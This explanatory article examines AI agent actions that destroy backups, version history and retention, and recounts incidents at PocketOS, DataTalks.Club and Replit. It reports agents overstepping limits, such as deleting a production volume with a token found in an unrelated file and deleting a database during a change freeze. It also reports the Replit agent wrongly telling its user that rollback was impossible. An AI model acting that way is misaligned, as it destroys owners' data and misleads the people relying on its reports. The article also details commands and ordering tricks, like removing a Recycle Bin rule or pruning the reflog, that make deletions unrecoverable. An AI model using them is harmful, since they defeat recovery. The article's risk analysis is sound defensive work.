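# AI agent actions that destroy the means of recovery, and whether they belong in the top risk tier

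## What does it mean to destroy the means of recovery?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on computer systems by issuing commands or calling tools. People now let agents manage files, code and databases for hours at a time, and some of the commands agents run delete backups, empty trash folders or erase version history. Such a command removes the chance to undo some other mistake but often does no immediate harm, which makes its risk hard to grade.

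Suppose an agent is working on a server whose disk is nearly full. It deletes last night's database backup to free space, and nothing breaks. An hour later it runs a faulty update that overwrites the live customer table. The whole table is lost unless an older backup exists, and even then everything customers entered since that backup is lost. If the agent had overwritten the table first and deleted the backup an hour later, anyone who noticed the damage within that hour could have restored the backup and lost only the changes made since last night.

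The swap helps only if somebody notices in time. Once the agent deletes the backup, the table is as lost as it was in the original order, so deleting a backup can make an earlier mistake permanent as well as a later one. Late discovery seems to be common. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incident reports about coding agents, found that in 16 of 30 episodes people noticed the problem only after damage had occurred, and that in no episode did anyone notice before the action began. (People rarely write a public report about a mistake they caught early, so the true share of late discoveries is probably lower.)

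### Agents, tool calls, gates and tiers

The model inside an agent only proposes actions, such as deleting a file, and ordinary software around it carries them out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness. It manages the credentials, determines which tools are available and controls whether a command runs.

A tool call is one action an agent asks software to carry out, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or a request to a cloud service. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard for connecting models to tools, the model selects a tool, a client program sends the call to the server that provides it, the server returns a result, and the client passes it to the model.

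A gate is a check that allows, pauses or refuses a tool call before it runs. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, users can write rules that allow, ask about or deny particular calls. The program applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, not the model, so an instruction in a prompt cannot loosen them. Claude Code also has an automatic gate, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks tool calls and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

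A tier is a risk level assigned to an action, and it determines whether the action runs freely, needs approval or is refused. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five tiers based on how reversible an action is: R0 (no effect), R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable at a known cost), R3 (hard to recover) and R4 (irreversible). It suggests that an agent act freely at R0, act and then notify someone at R1, ask at R2 unless it has a pre-approved budget, ask every time at R3, and never act on its own at R4. The dispute is over where deleting a backup belongs on a scale like this.

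### What people restore from

A means of recovery is any stored copy, history or delay that lets someone bring back an earlier state. The most familiar is the backup. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a backup as a periodic copy of data onto another set of storage devices, some of which may be offline. A file backup covers selected files or folders, and an image backup covers a whole device.

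A snapshot is a saved image of a disk or database at one moment. It takes up little space because it stores only the parts that differ from the source data. If the source data is lost, the snapshot is often useless, so someone with many snapshots but no other backups can be much less protected than they appear.

Version history keeps earlier versions of a file. Programmers mostly use Git for this, which records each set of changes as a commit and also keeps a reflog, a temporary record of where each branch pointed before. Some cloud storage services also keep earlier versions of files.

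Moving a file to a trash folder hides it, but it can still be restored until someone empties the folder or a time limit expires. Cloud services often call this soft delete.

The retention period is how long a copy or a deleted item survives before the system permanently removes it. It sets how late a person can discover a mistake and still undo it. With hourly snapshots and a 48-hour retention period, an engineer who finds on Tuesday morning that a script corrupted a table on Monday morning can restore the table from a snapshot taken within the hour before the error. With a six-hour period, the last good snapshot would have expired on Monday afternoon.

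### The three forms

A recovery-destroying action is one that removes, disables or shortens the life of a means of recovery. The simplest form is deleting a copy, as when an agent removes last night's backup, drops a snapshot or empties the trash.

An agent can also leave a backup in place but delete the record needed to find it. Windows, for example, keeps a catalogue of its backups. If an agent deletes it, the backup files may still be on the disk, but the restore program has no list of them. An expert can sometimes rebuild a missing record, but losing an encryption key is usually permanent because nobody can read the encrypted backup without it.

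Switching off or shortening future protection is the slowest way to destroy the means of recovery. An agent might disable a nightly backup job because it slows down a migration, and then never turn it back on. The existing copies are still there the next morning, but they expire one by one and nothing replaces them. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe attackers who exploit this delay by interfering with the backup process, waiting until the only remaining copies are too old to be of use, and then attacking the main data. An agent can create the same conditions without planning to.

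Security specialists have treated these actions as a category of their own since at least 2019. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry called *Inhibit System Recovery* that covers all three forms: deleting backups and snapshots, deleting the Windows backup catalogue, and disabling versioning and backup policies. ATT&CK lists "Data Destruction" separately, and describes disabling recovery as a way for attackers to add to the effects of destruction or encryption. The forms can overlap, because changing a setting can immediately delete existing copies. In one of ATT&CK's examples, the Ryuk ransomware resized the space that Windows sets aside for its shadow copies (a kind of snapshot), which forced Windows to delete existing ones.

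The attackers in the catalogue want to do harm, while an agent clearing disk space generally does not. This difference matters a lot for how often the action precedes a disaster, but much less for the definition, because the commands and the resulting state of the system are the same.

### What makes a means of recovery real

A file is a means of recovery only if it holds the full earlier state, someone with authority can write that state back, and the restore works. A file with "backup" in its name may not meet these conditions.

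People often overestimate how much they have saved. A Git diff lists changes only to source files under version control. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a coding agent may also install packages, fill databases, modify configuration and start services, none of which appears in the diff. Undoing a change can also fail to restore some of Git's own state. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool make a commit during an unfinished merge and then ran the documented undo. This restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but not the markers that show a merge is in progress.

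Recovery also requires someone with the authority to restore the data. A perfect copy does no good in an account that nobody can write from. Waghmare and Sufi set a stricter standard than the one above, requiring that the actor whose call is being assessed can already write the old state back without another person's help. This suits their purpose of deciding when an agent may act alone. For deciding whether data can be recovered at all, it is enough that a database administrator can run the restore. They also require that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. This does limit what can be undone, since restoring a backup cannot make the recipients of an email forget it, but the limit concerns disclosure, and deleting a backup does not change it.

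People mostly find out whether a restore works by trying one. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend periodic test restores because, for example, someone can back up a live database without the techniques that keep it consistent and end up with a copy that does not support a satisfactory recovery.

Public reports show that an agent system's recovery mechanism can run and still fail to restore everything the user needs. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 reports in which someone used such a mechanism in a real run. Only 19 describe a full recovery, while 54 describe a partial one, 45 describe a failure, and 10 are unclear. Rollback, which undoes the agent's own changes, fully recovered the run in 1 of 15 reports. In one case, a user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. These figures are not failure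 rates, because most of the reports come from GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks, and Hapuarachchi warns that successful recoveries are likely under-reported.

A successful restore can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and another writer change it afterwards, then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in every such test. A three-way merge (which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version) removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits touched the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person. Because restoring can overwrite later work, a careful operator copies the current state first.

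These conditions complicate the definition, because deleting a backup that would never have restored destroys nothing of value. Neither the agent nor the gate is likely to know whether the backup works when the call arrives, since nobody runs a test restore before every deletion. It is therefore sensible to treat a backup as working unless someone has shown that it isn't. For ordinary deletions, however, an agent should not count on a backup that nobody has tested.

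### Ordinary deletion, deleted logs, and commands that do both

Ordinary deletion removes data while a copy remains somewhere else. An agent that deletes a source file does little harm if yesterday's commit contains the file. The same command can also delete the only copy of a file, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether another copy exists elsewhere in the system. Deleting live data that has no copy is irreversible too, but the loss is immediate and somebody will probably notice it. When an agent deletes a backup, the live data is still there, so nobody has a reason to check the backup.

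Tool labels do not capture this difference. A tool that follows the Model Context Protocol can come with four yes-or-no hints, which a post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes as a basic risk vocabulary. They cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or additive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. None of them records whether a call removes a means of recovery. Deleting an old draft and deleting the only backup would both count as destructive. Shortening a retention period might not count as destructive at all, since it appears only to change a number in the settings.

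Deleting logs is a different kind of act again. A log records what happened: which command ran, when, and under whose account. Someone who deletes it makes the event harder to investigate, but the backup restores just as well without it. The reverse also holds, and a system can have excellent logs and no way back. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37 of them, but recovery in only 2. (That measures what the authors of those documents chose to describe, and the systems may have more.)

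Logs have the best recovery record of any mechanism in Hapuarachchi's collection, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because a saved transcript let the operator work out what had gone wrong. A log that contains the old values can itself serve as a means of recovery. Many databases keep a transaction log that an administrator can replay to rebuild the data up to a chosen moment, and Git's reflog lets a user find commits that no branch points to any more. Deleting either of these is a recovery-destroying action even though both are called logs, because the contents matter more than the name.

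Finally, one command can delete live data and its backups together. A Git project normally keeps its local history in a hidden folder inside the project folder, so deleting the project folder removes both the files and their history. Deleting a disk can also destroy snapshots that use it as their base. For this reason, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend that copies meant for recovery from an attack not depend on the production data. Without that separation, the two steps in the opening example happen at the same time, with no hour between them in which someone could notice.

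## What exactly do these commands remove, and what is left afterwards?

Most storage systems delete data in two steps. The first hides the data, for example by moving a branch or marking a file as deleted, and the second erases it, often days or weeks later. People can recover the data between the two steps, so the worst commands are usually those that trigger the second step early. Many of these commands look like routine cleanup.

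### What a force push drops

Suppose the shared branch `main` on a server contains three commits, A, B and C, each built on the one before. An agent has an old copy that ends at A. It adds its own commit, D, and tries to push. Git refuses, because moving `main` to D would drop B and C from the branch. According to Git's manual, a push may normally move a branch only to a commit that builds on the current one. A force push, which adds the flag `--force`, switches this check off:

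```
Before:   A---B---C     main

After:    A---D         main
           \
            B---C       (no branch)
```

B and C are still on the server's disk, but no branch leads to them, so they are "unreachable" in Git's terms. They are missing from the project's history, and a new clone (a full copy of the repository) normally won't include them. They disappear permanently only when garbage collection, Git's cleanup routine, runs on the server and they are old enough to erase.

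An agent can do the same damage without typing "force" by putting a plus sign in front of the branch name. The `--mirror` option makes the server match the local copy, which can overwrite some branches and delete others. Deleting a branch doesn't require a force flag either. The command `git push origin :dev` removes the branch `dev` from the server, even if its commits are on no other branch. The force flag also applies to every branch in the push, so under some settings an agent that means to replace one branch also overwrites others where its copy was out of date. A server's administrator can forbid forced updates and branch deletions, and the agent can't override that with any flag.

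Git also offers a safer version, `--force-with-lease`, which refuses the push if the server's branch differs from the agent's last record of it. In the example, the agent's record has `main` at A while the server has it at C, so the push fails and B and C stay on the server's branch.

This protection is known to fail when a code editor runs `git fetch` in the background, as many do. The fetch updates the agent's record to C even though nobody has looked at B or C, so the lease matches and the push goes through. The agent can avoid this by naming the exact commit it expects to replace, or by adding `--force-if-includes`, which checks that the local branch has at some point incorporated the fetched work. Adding plain `--force` to the same command disables the lease. A lease also doesn't protect work the agent has already fetched. If the agent has fetched B and C and decides to discard them,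 it can name C as the expected commit, and the push will succeed.

### How long the dropped commits last

The reflog, Git's record of where each branch previously pointed, is usually the easiest way to recover commits. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the branch no longer contains the commit, as with B and C. Garbage collection can erase a commit only after its reflog entry has expired and the commit is more than two weeks old.

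These periods are minimums. Certain Git commands start garbage collection automatically when they find that a repository has roughly 6,700 loose objects, or more than 50 of the larger files into which Git packs them. An unreachable commit in a quiet repository can therefore survive for months.

However, the server may have no reflog. By default, Git keeps a reflog in a repository that has working files, such as the one on a programmer's laptop, but not in a "bare" repository, which is the usual kind on a server. On a plain Git server with default settings, only the two-week rule protects B and C. Git measures those two weeks from the time the stored object was last modified, not from the force push, so if B had already been on the server for a month, the next cleanup might erase it.

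Other people's clones often offer a better chance of recovery. The colleague who wrote B and C probably still has them on a local branch, and can combine them with D and push the result. The agent may never have downloaded them to its own clone. If another agent wrote B and C in a temporary container that has since shut down, there may be no clone left that contains them.

Commercial hosting services tend to keep more than a plain server does. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that after a force push, the old commits may still be accessible in clones and forks, through pull requests, and at web addresses containing the commit's hash (the long identifier Git computes for each commit). The warning is meant for people who have published a password by mistake, but those same copies may let someone recover work that an agent has overwritten. GitHub makes its pull-request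 references read-only, so even a forced mirror push cannot remove them. Users who want the commits removed must ask GitHub's support staff, who help only with sensitive data.

In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov pushed a file containing a made-up password to GitHub, then removed it with a force push. A new clone did not contain the commit, but Brizinov could still open it on GitHub by its hash. Brizinov also opened a commit from a stranger's repository ten years after a force push had dropped it, and suspects from these examples that GitHub never deletes such commits. This may be partly because of how GitHub stores forks. According to GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views*, GitHub saves the commits of a repository and all its forks together, so a commit that one of them drops stays visible through the fork network.

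To restore C on GitHub, someone first has to find its hash. Until 2023 this could mean writing to the support team. GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023) announced a page where anyone with read access can find force pushes and compare the repository before and after each. Someone with write access can then create a branch at the old commit. Old commits probably also survive on Bitbucket, a competing service, since Atlassian's *What to do if you've committed sensitive data to a Bitbucket Cloud* tells users to open a support case if they want garbage collection to remove them.

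After an entire GitHub repository is deleted, its owner has 90 days to restore it, according to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*. If the repository belonged to an organization, the organization's owners can restore it within that time. If forks of the repository still exist, the owner needs help from GitHub support to restore it. Restoring a repository does not restore its team permissions.

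### Why expiring the reflog and pruning is worse

After a force push, two more commands can together delete the commits it removed from the branch. `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` empties the reflog, and `git gc --prune=now` erases every unreachable object regardless of its age. Pruning alone leaves the commits that are still listed in the reflog. If the agent only expires the reflog, the commits stay on disk for the rest of the two-week period, but finding them requires scanning for unreferenced objects or having a note of the hash.

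Running the two commands together skips both waiting periods. A force push moves one branch's pointer and leaves the old commits in place, but these commands delete the old commits across the whole repository. An engineer loses, all at once, every commit they amended, rebased or reset away in the past month and might still want back. Git doesn't refuse the commands as it can refuse a push, because deleting objects that no branch uses is normal cleanup.

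The commands delete data only from the repository where they run. On a laptop, they cannot delete the copies of commits held by the server or a colleague, so the main loss is work that nobody pushed. On a self-run server, they erase B and C immediately, and only clones can still have copies. An agent could easily run both commands with good intentions, since they do free disk space.

### Databases: automatic backups and manual snapshots

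In Amazon RDS, the managed database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), how long a backup lasts depends on how it was made. RDS removes automated backups when their retention period ends, but it keeps manual snapshots, which a person or program requests, until someone deletes them.

According to AWS's *Backup retention period*, the default retention period is seven days for a database created in the web console and one day for a database created through the API or the command line. A single database can have a period of 0 to 35 days. Agents normally work through the API or the command line, so a database that an agent sets up will keep backups for one day unless the agent or its instructions specify a longer period. Deletion protection, which blocks deletion until someone turns it off, is on by default for databases created in the console. An agent with permission to change the database's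 settings can turn it off with a single command, without causing an outage that would alert anyone.

When deleting an RDS database, the caller chooses separately whether to take a final snapshot and whether to retain the automated backups, as AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains. The final snapshot does not expire, but retained automated backups expire after the retention period that was in force when the database was deleted. An agent that shortens this period to one day and deletes the database an hour later therefore also shortens the time in which anyone can use the retained backups.

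Deleting an RDS database also deletes its automated backups unless the caller asks to keep them, and AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* states that nobody can recover the deleted backups. Manual snapshots survive, and so do any automated backups that RDS has already copied to another region. If the caller uses `--skip-final-snapshot` and doesn't ask to retain backups, the customer can't recover a database that has no manual snapshots and no copies in another region.

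RDS also cannot take a final snapshot of a failed database, which is the kind an agent may be most inclined to delete. It can take one only while the database is in its normal "available" state, and AWS requires the caller to skip the snapshot if the database has failed. An agent that deletes a broken database to build a new one must therefore rely on whatever backups already exist.

AWS advises customers who delete a database by accident to contact its support team immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. This is in slight tension with the statement that deleted backups are unrecoverable. Contacting support is worth trying, but a gate should not count it as a means of recovery, because AWS says only that it might work.

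### Disks and their snapshots

When someone deletes a disk volume on AWS, its snapshots remain. Railway, a smaller cloud host, kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so when an agent at the company PocketOS deleted a volume in April 2026, it deleted the backups too (Smith, 2026, *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo*). An agent cannot tell from the words "delete volume" whether the backups will survive.

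Snapshots of AWS disks are incremental, so each one stores only the blocks that changed since the previous one. Deleting Tuesday's snapshot doesn't damage Wednesday's, because according to AWS's *DeleteSnapshot* the service removes only data that no other snapshot needs. The customer can no longer return to Tuesday but keeps every other restore point. Deleting the last remaining snapshot is a much bigger loss than deleting one of thirty, although the command is identical apart from the snapshot's ID.

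AWS erases a deleted snapshot immediately unless the customer has set up a feature called Recycle Bin. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* tells customers to create retention rules in each region they want to protect, and a rule can cover either all resources of one type or only those with a particular tag. A deleted snapshot that matches a rule stays in the bin for the period the rule sets, and a user with the right permissions can restore it during that time. After that, AWS's *Recover deleted Amazon EBS snapshots and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin* describes the loss as permanent.

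Whether a deleted snapshot can be recovered depends on the order of operations. AWS fixes the retention period at the moment of deletion, so if an agent deletes a snapshot and then removes the rule, the snapshot stays in the bin. If the agent removes the rule first, deleting the snapshot destroys it immediately. Editing the snapshot's tags before deletion so that the rule no longer matches has the same effect, though a tag edit looks about as harmless as any action an agent can take. AWS recommends this method in its troubleshooting advice for customers who need to get rid of a snapshot.

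### Object storage: markers and versions

Amazon S3 stores files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that if the owner has turned versioning on, an ordinary delete request only adds a delete marker on top of the stored versions. Programs that request the file then get a "not found" error, but every version is still there. Without versioning, the same request removes the only copy.

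A delete request that names a version ID permanently erases that version. In the web console, the user must first type "permanently delete", but a program calling the API doesn't have to confirm. AWS's sample Python code for erasing an object and all its history does the deletion in one line, which selects versions by the beginning of the object's name. Given the name `report`, it would also erase every version of `report-2025` and `report-final`.

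AWS's *Managing delete markers* instructs users to restore an object hidden behind a delete marker by permanently deleting the marker. This uses the same kind of request, and the same confirmation in the console, as permanently deleting a version of the object. Only the version ID determines whether the request restores the object or destroys one of its versions. A rule that blocks all deletions by version ID would therefore stop an agent from undoing its own mistake.

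Once versioning is on, the owner can suspend it but cannot fully reverse it. After suspension, existing versions with IDs stay, but new files get the version ID "null", and each new upload under the same name replaces the previous null version. According to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*, an ordinary delete in this state erases the null version, if there is one, and adds a delete marker. The result looks like a normal soft delete, but the latest contents are gone. Files from before the owner first enabled versioning also have the null ID, so they can be lost in the same way.

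Expiry rules can erase versions without a delete request. In a versioned S3 bucket, a rule that "expires" current versions after a set time only adds a delete marker. A second kind of rule permanently removes older versions. With both rules in place, S3 first hides a file and later erases it. An agent has a reason to add the second kind, because AWS charges for every stored version and old versions can make up much of the bill. The loss may go unnoticed for weeks, until somebody needs a version that the rule has removed.

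### Trash folders

Trash folders follow the same two steps, with fixed periods that vary between services. According to figures Smith reports from HYCU, a company that sells backups, deleted items remain for 93 days on SharePoint, 60 on Jira and 15 on Salesforce. Emptying the trash ends the period early. On a personal computer, the agent may never use the trash, because it is a feature of the desktop's file manager and the shell command `rm` bypasses it.

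HYCU's head of research and development in India, Amarnath Rampratap, gave Smith several reasons why these periods protect less than they seem to against an agent. A trash folder catches deletions but not overwrites, so it doesn't save the original contents of a file that an agent overwrites. Some API calls delete items without sending them to the trash. And an agent stuck in a loop that changes 50 records a minute makes 72,000 changes a day, which Rampratap argues could exhaust a trash folder's capacity long before the period ends. HYCU has an interest in making built-in protection look weak, but the first two points are easy to check on any service and apply at any agent speed. The third depends on the trash folder's capacity and what the service does when the folder is full.

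### Retention settings, backup jobs and encryption keys

A few commands destroy means of recovery without containing a word like "delete". On RDS, for example, setting the backup retention period to 0 turns off automated backups, according to AWS. The live database keeps running as before. An agent might do this to speed up a large import and never change the setting back. If a faulty script damaged the database a month later, no automated backup would contain that month's work, and only a manual snapshot taken in the meantime could restore any of it.

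Shortening the RDS backup retention period is milder than setting it to zero, because RDS keeps making new backups. Going from 35 days to 7 gives the customer four fewer weeks to discover a mistake.

Stopping a separate backup job removes protection gradually. If the storage keeps each copy for seven days, the last one expires about a week after the job stops. Meanwhile, the newest copy grows older every day, so someone who restores it on the fifth day loses five days of work. Restarting the job produces new copies but cannot recreate the ones it missed. Until the last copy expires, any administrator who notices can limit the loss by running the job by hand.

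Deleting an encryption key is the most drastic of the less visible ways to prevent recovery. Backup systems commonly encrypt many copies under one key, so deleting it can make years of backups unreadable, including copies in other regions or accounts that depend on it. The files keep their names and sizes, so an agent or administrator who lists them will still see a full set of backups. Some key services impose a waiting period during which an administrator can cancel the deletion. Once the key is gone, recovery depends on a spare copy of it or on a backup that used a different key. Disabling a key is much safer because an administrator can enable it again.

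### What survives each action

The table entries apply to default settings unless otherwise noted. "Until deleted" means the copy has no expiry date, though an agent with enough permissions could still delete it.

| Action | What it removes | What survives | For how long | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force push to a plain Git server | The branch's path to the dropped commits | The commits on disk, and copies in clones | On the server, until garbage collection finds them over two weeks old | The server's administrator, or anyone with a clone and push access |
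| Force push on GitHub | The branch's path to the dropped commits | The commits, by hash and often through pull requests or forks | No stated limit; Brizinov found one after ten years | Anyone with write access who finds the hash |
| Expiring the reflog, then pruning with "now" | All unreachable commits in that repository | Commits on branches, and copies elsewhere | Nothing unreachable survives locally | Someone with another copy |
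| Deleting a GitHub repository | Access to the whole repository | A hidden copy | 90 days | The owner, or support if forks remain |
| Deleting an RDS database | Live data and automated backups, unless the caller retains them | Manual snapshots, a final snapshot if requested, backups copied to another region | Snapshots until deleted; retained backups for up to 35 days | Account users with restore permission; perhaps AWS support within six days |
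| Setting RDS backup retention to 0 | Future automated backups | Live data and manual snapshots | Until deleted | Account users, from manual snapshots |
| Deleting an AWS disk volume | The live disk | Its snapshots | Until deleted | Account users with permission |
| Deleting an AWS disk snapshot | One restore point | Other snapshots; the deleted one too, if a Recycle Bin rule matches | In the bin, for the period the rule sets | Users with access to the Recycle Bin |
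| Ordinary S3 delete, versioning on | Nothing; it hides the object | Every version | Until deleted or until an expiry rule applies | A user who can delete the marker |
| S3 delete that names a version | That version, permanently | Other versions | Until deleted or until an expiry rule applies | Nobody, for the erased version |
| Ordinary S3 delete, versioning suspended | The null version, permanently | Versions with their own IDs | Until deleted or until an expiry rule applies | A user with access, for those versions only |
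| S3 expiry rule for old versions | Old versions as they reach the set age | The current version | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Nobody, for the erased versions |
| Emptying a trash folder | The items in it | Separate backups, if any | As long as the backup system keeps them | Whoever runs the backups |
| Stopping a backup job | Future copies | Existing copies | Until each one expires | Whoever runs the backups |
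| Deleting an encryption key | The ability to read every backup under that key | Unreadable files | The key itself, until any waiting period ends | A key administrator during the wait; afterwards, only someone with a spare key |

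## What happened when agents deleted data, and what decided whether it came back?

Four incidents between July 2025 and November 2026 have public accounts detailed enough to trace what happened to copies of the data. In each, an agent deleted data that somebody needed, and the owner seems to have recovered all or nearly all of it. In two of them, at the software company PocketOS and the online school DataTalks.Club, the command that deleted the live data also removed every recent backup the owner could reach. Each recovered its data because its hosting company still had a copy that customers couldn't see.

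### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day.

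The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which Railway carried out immediately, with no confirmation step. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

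When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action, though this one fits the facts. The agent also quoted a standing rule against running destructive Git commands, such as force pushes, unless the user asks for them. The rule doesn't literally cover a request to a cloud host, but the agent called deleting a volume far worse than a force push.

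The backups stored inside the volume disappeared from Crane's account along with it, and the newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up within those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

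Railway published its own version of events in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Railway agree that the token gave access to everything in the account, but disagree about why. Crane wrote that Railway had no way to limit a token to certain operations or environments. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab adds that a person who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the older API route the agent used had no such delay. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so the same delay on the API route would have left enough time to undo it.

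### What PocketOS got back, and from where

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within those first ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Cooper then told Crane in a message that Railway had the data, and Crane announced it in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), dates the announcement to Sunday.

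Crane and Cooper both said the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when they made contact with each other. PocketOS got its data back about two days after the deletion, and most of that time was spent reaching someone who could find the copy.

PocketOS probably recovered all or nearly all of its data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Crane, who had been publicly furious with Railway and was consulting lawyers, confirmed the recovery. But PC Gamer's *Here we go again* describes the restored copy as a more recent backup. If Railway made that backup some hours before the deletion, a few hours of bookings could be missing. Neither Crane's announcement nor Abdelwahab's account gives the time of the last recovered record.

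It is harder to establish which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab mentions off-site "disaster backups", which Railway keeps against hardware failure and similar events whether or not a customer has set up backups. But Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion spread to the backups so that they looked unavailable in the dashboard. This suggests the agent's request may have removed the listing of the customer's backups and left the backups themselves intact for a while. Cooper's statement to ABC mentions both kinds of backup. Which kind Railway used made no difference to Crane that weekend, because only Railway could reach either.

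Railway hasn't been able to recover data for every customer. After the PocketOS recovery, docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of help on Railway's forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A database command had deleted a small education business's bookings, customers and financial records, and the business had no backups on its dashboard. (The post doesn't mention an agent.) According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway could rescue PocketOS because the agent had deleted a volume, which is an event in Railway's own infrastructure. In this case the command had deleted only the volume's contents, so Railway had nothing to roll back. The owner was left trying to rebuild the data from the database's transaction log.

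In another forum thread, *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, Railway's support bot told a customer that the company has no internal snapshots of a database unless the customer enabled backups beforehand. That seems inconsistent with Railway keeping disaster backups for everyone. The bot may have been wrong, or Railway may keep such copies but not offer them for every kind of loss. Either way, a customer planning for an agent's mistakes can't rely on them.

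Railway has since changed the API so that every volume deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and it now delays deleting the backups as well. The request that took down PocketOS would now hide the volume during that time instead of deleting it immediately.

### DataTalks.Club and the hidden snapshot

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by its founder Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how a Claude Code agent deleted the club's course platform on the night of 26 February 2026. The platform's database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

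Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing the resources it is responsible for, and Grigorev had left that file on an old computer. The mistake then unfolded in steps:

1. On the new computer Terraform had no list, so it treated the whole platform as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it.
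2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and went to fetch the original state file from the old computer.
3. The agent unpacked the archive containing that file, and the list of duplicates gave way to a list of the real production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list, as a cleaner method than removing the duplicates one at a time.

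Grigorev saw the proposal and agreed with it. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had told the agent not to touch production and was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts. He blames himself for the loss, partly because the agent had advised him at the start to keep the new project separate and he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

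Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 AM. Then he found that the backups were gone too. The event log still listed one made that morning, but he couldn't reach it from the entry. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support staff answered within about 40 minutes. They confirmed that the request had been to delete both the database and its snapshots, but they found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. AWS made it visible in his account the following night, 24 hours after the deletion. He rebuilt the database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported the recovery.

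In this case, AWS recovered more than its documentation suggests is possible when backups are deleted along with a database, but one success doesn't show how often AWS could do this. If the hidden snapshot was the one from 2 AM, it was missing anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion, so the recovery may have been slightly incomplete. Grigorev describes the database as fully restored and doesn't mention a gap.

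While he waited, he had to plan for the data not coming back. He thought he could find a way to rescue the course then in progress, but the data for older courses would have been lost permanently. He now copies each night's backup to storage that Terraform doesn't manage. An automatic job also restores the backup into a fresh database every night and runs a query on it, so he would learn within a day if restores stopped working.

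### Replit's agent was wrong about its own rollback

Replit is a service where people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

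The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore databases. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. The next day, he wrote that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin most likely used Replit's own rollback.

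The data was still recoverable, but the agent's wrong answer could have made the loss permanent. A user who believes that every version is gone has no reason to try a restore, and may abandon the project or let the saved versions expire. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, the rollback covered database changes, so a few minutes of reading would have turned up evidence against the agent's claim. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent.

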